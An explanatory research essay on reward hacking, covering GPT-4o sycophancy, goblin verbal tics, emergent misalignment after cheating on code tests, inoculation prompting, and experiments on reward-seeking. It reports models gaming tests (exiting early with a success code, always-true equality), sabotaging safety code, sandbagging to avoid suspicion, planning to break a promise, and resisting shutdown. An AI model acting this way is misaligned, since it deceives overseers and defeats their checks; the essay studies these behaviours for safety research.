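OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

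To illustrate how this could happen with invented numbers, suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal but 3 points higher on user feedback. If feedback makes up 20% of the total, the flattering reply trails by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. At 30%, it leads by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 points, and training starts to favor flattery.

This could have happened even if the feedback signal was accurate. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, review experiments with 2,405 people, some of whom received advice that validated their side of a conflict. That advice made them less willing to accept responsibility or repair the relationship, yet they rated the validating assistants higher. Thumbs-up data could therefore reward unhelpful advice even when it accurately records what people like.

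Automated tests before the release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update, mainly because of the user trial. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so this one was a poor check on a model that OpenAI had trained to earn thumbs-up ratings.

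By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night it changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release.

OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. The company called its explanation an early assessment, and the update had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. It published no comparison between versions trained with and without the signal, and no measurements of sycophancy before and after. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. That fits the later explanation but isn't independent evidence, because it comes from the same company.

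The update meets the first part of the definition of an alignment hazard because it pushed replies toward something OpenAI did not want. The second part is harder to judge. The usual checks missed the problem, and users had the faulty version for about four days, but OpenAI gave no figures on the resulting harm.

### The goblins

OpenAI had a better chance to trace a habit back to a reward when its models started mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked that the investigation include the word. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%.

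The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI noticed that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality with instructions to be playful. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was on average nearly 80 times as frequent in them as in other responses.

The instructions alone might have caused that, so OpenAI also examined the training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. A signal unaffected by the words would have done so in about half.

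Ordinary responses had also begun to mention goblins, although this reward applied only to training with the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI tracked responses with and without those instructions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both groups. It thinks the habit spread partly because later models were trained on earlier models' outputs. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. The same investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other verbal tics.

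OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned creatures even more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI therefore instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo reported in *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* that the instruction appeared twice.

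This is stronger evidence than OpenAI offered for GPT-4o, but the audit found only that the reward favored outputs containing creature words, not that it favored the words themselves. An output that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to favor playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the output again would show whether the word itself raised the score.

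The parallel rise with and without the Nerdy instructions is consistent with the habit spreading from one to the other. But anything that encouraged creature words throughout training would produce the same pattern, and OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. Training the same model twice, once with the reward and once without, would distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI reports no such experiment. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen a habit that already appears in some outputs, and OpenAI does not explain why the model mentioned goblins in the first place.

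### Shrinking explanations

Liu and colleagues at Meta trained language models to decide whether online content broke a policy. The models were supposed to reason through the policy and then give a true-or-false label, but the basic reward depended on the label. During training, explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some were nearly empty.

A separate measure of factual errors seemed to improve at the same time. Liu and colleagues attribute this mostly to the shorter explanations, which contained fewer statements that could be wrong.

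The researchers describe the collapse as reward hacking, in which the model learned to skip the reasoning and go straight to the label. But a reward that doesn't depend on the explanation doesn't favor a short one. They also adjusted their training method to reduce a length bias in its updates, so some of the shrinkage may have come from the method.

They then added rewards for explanations of a suitable length and for reasoning that met a rubric. For one model, Qwen3 8B, the length reward made no difference to F1, a measure that combines how many violations the model catches with how often its accusations are right. Adding the rubric reward raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.61. This suggests the lost reasoning had been useful, though the uncertainty ranges overlap (0.38 to 0.60 before and 0.51 to 0.71 after).

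### Self-praise in creative writing

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Alibaba on creative-writing tasks, mostly in Chinese, using a conventional reward model that gives each piece a single score. The trained model padded its work with explanations of how well it had met the request, which made up about 22% of the average response. The figure was about 4% for a second model, trained with a judge that compares two pieces at a time.

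Some of the first model's writing eventually became unreadable, but the model still scored higher than the second on WritingBench, a public test of writing (8.87 versus 8.29). The first model scored lower on the researchers' own evaluator (2.83 versus 3.84), which they found to agree well with people.

The pairwise judge gave better results in training than the conventional reward model, even though it was worse at predicting which of two ordinary pieces people preferred (57.5% against 64.7% on one set). But the models trained with them also used different training algorithms, so the judge may not explain the whole improvement. The advantage was much smaller for models that had first learned from good examples. In a human comparison of 166 pairs, the pairwise-trained version won 28, lost 18 and tied 120.

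*Rubric Curriculum RL*, a paper from November 2026, reports that a model trained on its own grading inserted strings of stray symbols into its stories. The stories also became more repetitive, although a different training scheme reduced repetition to below the starting level.

### Limiting drift from the starting model

The usual drift limit is a penalty. Instead of maximizing the average score, training maximizes:

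average score − *λ* × KL

A larger *λ* keeps the model closer to its starting point. The best possible result under this penalty has a simple form, which Aouad and colleagues use in their experiments:

P(*y*) ∝ P₀(*y*) × *e*<sup>*r*(*y*)/*λ*</sup>

Here *r*(*y*) is the score of answer *y*. With *λ* = 1, an extra point makes an answer 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. The penalty therefore protects against absurd answers that the starting model would almost never write.

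Zhang's gibberish, for instance, outscored normal answers by about 26 points. Suppose the starting model writes it with probability 10<sup>−100</sup>. With *λ* = 1, the score gap multiplies its odds relative to normal answers by *e*<sup>26</sup>, or about 10<sup>11</sup>, so it stays vanishingly rare. With *λ* = 0.1, the factor is about 10<sup>113</sup>, and the ideal model would write almost nothing else.

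Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At any given KL, the gold score was no better with a penalty than without one, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Liu and colleagues turned the penalty off because their models performed better without it. The rubric training in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also had no KL penalty, although it deducted points from very long answers. Dropping the penalty makes sense if the aim is to change a model's behavior a lot. The explanations from Liu's models got shorter with the penalty off, but without a matching run with it on, it is unclear whether the penalty would have prevented that.

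A drift limit also barely constrains small, specific habits. If the share of replies that mention a goblin rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 and nothing else changed, the KL would be about 0.0014, compared with 1.8 for best-of-16. A limit strict enough to prevent this increase would also prevent almost all learning.

### Knowing when to stop

The training score usually keeps rising past the peak, so stopping there requires another measure. Yang and colleagues used a stronger grader, but only for occasional checks because it cost at least 20 times as much as the training grader.

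They also tried to make longer training safer by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each step, so that no single trick would raise the score every time. Late in training on science questions, the stronger grader's score averaged about 57% with this method and 50% without it. But ordinary training had peaked at 67.5%, so stopping it near that point would have produced a better score than either.

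Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside grader. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap should shrink as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

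This signal can't reveal a fault in the rubric. With the stronger grader, the signal kept improving until near the end of training, yet the panel preferred the starting model's answers when judging without the rubric. Early stopping also could not have prevented the GPT-4o release, because OpenAI was not measuring sycophancy at launch.

Instead of stopping, developers can collect new comparisons on the model's latest answers and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance *d* into *k* such rounds would add *βd* ln *k* to the gold score. They did not test this, and the calculation assumes that *α* and *β* are the same in every round and that the rounds' distances sum to *d*.

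### Auditing the reward signals

An auditor checking a reward can follow the example of OpenAI's goblin investigation. The auditor picks a feature, collects outputs for the same task with and without it, and compares the two groups' average scores on each reward signal. The outputs should come from the same task because some tasks legitimately call for goblins, and the signals should be checked separately because a combined score can hide the one at fault.

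Developers could run this audit on sample outputs before training, instead of waiting for a habit to appear, but they would still have to know what to look for. Software can count every word and flag those that a reward favors, so "goblin" would be fairly easy to find. Sycophancy is harder to find, because the same sentence of agreement can be flattery in one conversation and correct in another. An auditor would need pairs of prompts, with the user right in one and wrong in the other, to check whether the reward favors agreement in both.

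Removing the faulty reward may not be enough either. By the time OpenAI found the reward that favored goblins, the habit was already in the training examples for its next model, so OpenAI had to clean those too.

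## When exploiting a score spreads to other behavior

The spread of the goblin habit was harmless. Researchers worry more about a model that learns to exploit a score in one kind of task and then deceives people or sabotages their work in another.

A grader may reward padding because it can't detect whether an answer helps anyone. The model being trained may still understand exactly what people want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an experimental version of OpenAI's o3. A user asked for an odd number, but a block of data in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model understood the request and explicitly disregarded it to satisfy the grader, so a better understanding of the request would not have helped.

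### Habit, misunderstanding and reward-seeking

A model can exploit a score out of habit, because it misunderstands the task, or because it acts on a belief about what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues call the last of these reward-seeking. As an example of habit, they mention a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level and learned only to run to the right.

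All of these can produce the same output during training. To tell them apart, researchers have to change something and see how the model responds:

| Change | Habit | Misunderstanding of the task | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain more clearly what the user wants | Exploit continues | Exploit stops | Exploit continues |
| Convince the model that the grader rewards something else | Exploit continues | Exploit continues | Behavior follows the new belief |

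Real cases can combine reward seeking with a misjudgment of the grader. OpenAI describes how a model might correctly recognize a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following them. Such a model could be seeking reward even though it fails to get it.

A model's written reasoning can sometimes show whether an exploit was deliberate. Højmark and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is hard to explain as a habit or a misunderstanding. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that this is a general trend. The post describes earlier exploits as mostly accidental, and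 says that recent models often reason about how they will be evaluated.

But as with trading agents, a model's stated reasoning is weak evidence of why it acted. Changing the belief is therefore the better test, though it takes much more work.

### Sabotage after cheating on code tests

The best-known evidence that exploiting a score can spread to harmful behavior comes from Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025). MacDiarmid and colleagues began with a model that had not yet learned to act as an assistant. They told it about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its instructions or by training it on synthetic documents that described them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train its Claude models.

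Automatic tests graded these tasks, and the cheats made the tests pass without a working solution. One cheat exited the program with a success code before the tests could run. Another created an object for which every equality check returned true.

The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to the tests. About half of its replies to simple questions about its goals contained reasoning about hiding its real aims. When the researchers had it work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behavior produces many other kinds.

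Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but the model still misbehaved when working as an agent. Preventing the cheating and using more varied safety training both worked better.

### Telling the model that cheating is acceptable

One remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model in its training instructions that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its misbehavior elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%.

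The cheats and the rewards were the same as before, so they alone can't explain why the model learned something different. A natural explanation is that the extra words changed what the act meant. A student who opens the answer key because the teacher asked the class to check its own work hasn't learned to cheat, but one who opens it secretly may come to think of himself as a cheat. Golechha, Black and Bloom suggest in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that emergent misalignment involves a step from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model", and permission would block that step.

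A less interesting explanation is that the model may simply learn to cheat when given an unusual instruction, and then not receive that instruction again after training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes inoculation prompting as moving the triggers for bad behavior outside the range of ordinary prompts.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) offers some support for this. Two small Qwen models solved arithmetic problems by writing an expression in one file, which code in another file checked. During training, the researchers added the sentence "If you do this without errors, the test will pass perfectly." The models exploited a loophole in the checker nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers removed the sentence, the cheating almost disappeared. The sentence doesn't say that cheating is acceptable, so something other than permission may have confined the cheating to training. However,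 this result concerns only the cheating, while Anthropic's result concerns the sabotage and deception that came with cheating.

To separate the explanations, researchers could train one model with an instruction that permits cheating and another with an equally conspicuous instruction that forbids it. If the instruction works only as a trigger, the two instructions should confine the bad behavior about equally well. If the meaning of the act matters, the model that learns to cheat when told not to should behave worse in other situations.

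Golechha and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute tried six versions of the instructions on a small open model, including ones that requested cheating, allowed it, forbade it or called it misaligned. The model learned to cheat under all six, soonest when asked to and latest when told not to. The effect on its other behavior was much less clear than in Anthropic's experiment, and on two tests the model misbehaved most with inoculation prompts. These results count somewhat against both explanations, but they come from one model with one set of training settings.

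Changing what a model believes may also be harder than changing its instructions. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on synthetic documents did not inoculate models against emergent misalignment from reward hacking.

### Repeating the experiment on open models

Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's models or its training tasks, so Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment with public models and tasks. They used two sizes of Olmo 3, a model whose training is fully documented, and two of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models. A good model solved only about 5% of the programming problems, which made cheating attractive.

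In one version, the prompt described the cheats and asked the model not to use them, but all four models learned to cheat under most settings. In another version, the models learned about the cheats only from roughly 70,000 synthetic documents. Both Olmo models then cheated, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The table shows how often the Olmo models in the second version misbehaved on four tests after learning to cheat. Each model size had two runs.

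| Model and run | General questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |

The 65% rate is alarming, but it comes from one of four tests, and the same model rarely misbehaved on the other three. A broadly malicious model should have misbehaved more on all four. Training can also change a model's behavior when it has no way to cheat, so each model needs to be compared with one from an otherwise identical run with the cheats disabled. The larger Olmo model clearly misbehaved more overall than its comparison model. The difference was less certain for the smaller one because its comparison model had also become slightly worse.

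The synthetic documents may also have contributed. Anthropic had found that they did no harm by themselves, but in this experiment two of the four models misbehaved more after training on them, before any reinforcement learning. When Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined the documents with the prompts, the largest GPT-OSS model ended up misbehaving less than it had originally.

The researchers think their models may have memorized three easy cheats instead of learning to look for exploits in general. A reader who experimented with one of the published models found some support for this. When the reader deleted all of the model's reasoning and had it continue from there, it still cheated in 20 out of 20 attempts. The model didn't need the reasoning to cheat, so the cheating looks more like a habit than the result of deliberation.

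*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reached a similar conclusion. Its model learned context-dependent exploits and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar tasks, but it didn't become more broadly misaligned. What it learned carried over very little, except to other situations where success or reward was fairly easy to get.

### Giving models conflicting beliefs

None of these experiments shows directly whether a model cares about its grader. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety research organization, tested this by changing what models believed about the grader.

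The researchers couldn't state the grader's preference in the prompt, because capable models may recognize this as a test. GPT-5.5 did so in one case and wrote the code that the user would prefer. Instead, the researchers fine-tuned models on invented articles, memos and transcripts, about 4,600 for each false belief. These described what different parties preferred but never showed an AI system acting on those preferences, so the models couldn't copy that behavior.

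Teaching one belief at a time did not work. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, and it read that European law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model might assume that users also like a style the grader rewards, and adopt it for that reason.

The researchers therefore taught two conflicting beliefs together. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones, and another copy learned the reverse. They compared the copies using:

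gap = logit *R*(grader prefers single, users double) − logit *R*(grader prefers double, users single)

Here *R* is the share of programs that use single quotation marks, and logit *R* is ln(*R* / (1 − *R*)). A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preferred style. Because the choice of quotation marks doesn't affect how the program runs, a general aim of writing good code shouldn't favor either style. The researchers also compared two other pairs of coding styles.

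They checked the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. It generally identified whom each model was trained to please, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers blame this on weak training, partly because the original model already favored the grader.

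They then examined four checkpoints, copies of o3 saved at different stages of a training run that developed its capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly, though the increase was uncertain in some sets. The gap changed much less when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the leadership, so later checkpoints had probably not just become better at absorbing documents.

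### Breaking a promise for the grader

Quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a particular editing tool, but it needed that tool to finish the task. One copy of the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while the other believed the reverse.

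| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before reading the documents, so the 87% rate afterward doesn't show that they taught it to lie. The documents had their large effect when they persuaded the model that the grader valued honesty. It then mostly kept its promise, even though it believed the leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

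In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then considers whether the grader would pass an honest answer, concludes that the tests would fail, and makes the promise while planning to break it. This is a clear case of a model that understood what its developers wanted and did something else. The researchers picked the transcript because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

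The same method also links cheating on tests to general reward-seeking. Another group had trained versions of two open models to cheat. On one coding style, the average difference in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Learning to cheat apparently made both models more responsive to the grader's supposed style preferences, although the effect on Kimi K2.5 was small.

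These results are probably the best evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but they may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3 before and after its reinforcement learning and reported no such effect. The o3 checkpoints were also not the version that OpenAI released, and the researchers limit their claims to the kinds of coding task they tested.

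A model that sides with its grader does not necessarily pursue reward above everything else. A comment on *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* suggests that o3 tries to "solve the task" in certain coding contexts and probably wouldn't take control of its own reward if it could. The commenter still thinks reinforcement learning could make capable models pursue something close enough to reward to be unsafe.

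If a model seeks reward, ordinary correction may work less well. Suppose developers catch it breaking promises and penalize it. It might learn to value honesty, or only that this grader checks for honesty. It would behave the same way in either case until it thought nobody was checking. Højmark and colleagues give reasons to expect this problem, but their *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* lists as its first open problem whether reward-seeking models are harder to align.

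### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

Working out what the grader wants is useful in almost any task, unlike a trick for passing one kind of test, which is useless in most others. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

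A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the tasks are so hard that exploits earn more than honest attempts. At the start, the odds of using a task-specific trick instead of making an honest attempt are 1 to 100, and the odds of reward-seeking are 1 to 1,000,000. Training multiplies the odds of a strategy by 1,000,000 if it earns extra reward throughout. If there are *K* kinds of task, each trick works in only one of them and gets 1/*K* of the training, so its odds are multiplied by 10<sup>6/*K*</sup>:

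| Kinds of task | Final odds of the trick, in its own task | Final odds of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 10 | 1 to 25 | 1 to 1 |

With one kind of task, the trick ends up far more likely than reward-seeking, although both get the same reward. With ten kinds, reward-seeking is 25 times as likely as the trick, because training on every task has strengthened it.

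*Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with a different toy model. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at first, enough variety in training can make it dominant. The variety needed roughly follows a power law in how rare reward-seeking was at the start.

The calculation assumes that what a model learns about pleasing one grader carries over completely to the others, which is much of what the experiments are meant to test. The o3 results fit the prediction but don't test it, because they compare different amounts of training rather than different levels of variety. A proper test would keep the amount of training the same and vary the number of kinds of task.

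Variety also favors other general strategies, including trying to do what people want, if the graders reward it equally well. This gives developers a reason to fix their graders, or to use inoculation prompts so that exploiting a loophole counts as following instructions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes this point about inoculation and says it is far from certain that models will come to seek reward or something similar.

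### Evidence from text graders

Nearly all of this evidence comes from code. In the experiments by Anthropic and by Golechha and colleagues, and in *Countdown-Code*, the models exploited automatic tests or checkers, which don't judge the quality of writing. Wang and colleagues distinguish padding and flattery, which exploit features that correlate with high scores, from rewriting a test, which interferes with how the score is produced. They suggest that the first kind of exploit can develop into the second, but results about tampering with tests can't establish that.

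*School of Reward Hacks*, by Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025), is more directly relevant because it includes harmless exploits of text graders. The researchers collected more than a thousand examples of exploits in small tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. A typical request included the scoring method, and the example answer earned a high score without doing the task well. The researchers then trained several models to imitate these answers.

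The models went on to exploit scores in new situations. When they could choose their grader, they tended to choose a less knowledgeable one, and when they could write their own scoring rule, they wrote one that gave them high scores. GPT-4.1 also developed unrelated bad behavior. It wrote fantasies about becoming a dictator, encouraged a user to poison her husband, and tried to avoid shutdown.

The preference for ignorant graders suggests that the models learned something about scoring in general, not only a few tricks. The worse behavior is harder to interpret. An answer that satisfies the stated measure but ignores the obvious purpose of the request is also deliberately unhelpful, so GPT-4.1 may have learned to treat users badly.

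The training was also artificial. The models copied exploits that other people had collected instead of discovering them by trying to raise a score. In real training, exploits would be mixed with many honest answers. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and say it needs confirmation with more realistic tasks and training.

Højmark and colleagues also mention a 2025 experiment in which Marks and colleagues used synthetic documents to teach a model what reward models prefer, and the model then behaved in the ways they prefer. This shows that a model can use knowledge of a text grader's preferences, but not that ordinary training would give it that knowledge or lead to sabotage.

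Exploiting text graders may do less harm than exploiting tests. If the spread depends on a model treating its own act as cheating, disabling a test should be worse than adding two unnecessary paragraphs. Many people write long answers in good faith, and a model trained on their writing might not associate length with dishonesty. Flattery or invented evidence could be different, since both can involve telling people things the model has reason to think are false.

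Inoculation may be harder with text graders, though. A developer who knows that a test can be bypassed can mention this in the instructions, but nobody at OpenAI could have given permission to exploit a preference for goblins before discovering it. A general instruction to get the highest score by any means would cover unknown biases, but it might also encourage the model to think about its grader.

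A more direct experiment would use reinforcement learning to train one model against a reward model with a known bias, such as a preference for agreeing with mistaken users, and another against a corrected version of that reward model. Researchers would then run Anthropic's tests of sabotage and deception on both models and compare the results. They could also repeat the biased training with an instruction that openly asks for agreement. If the instruction reduced sabotage while the model still agreed just as often, that would suggest that the way a model interprets its own flattery affects what else it learns.
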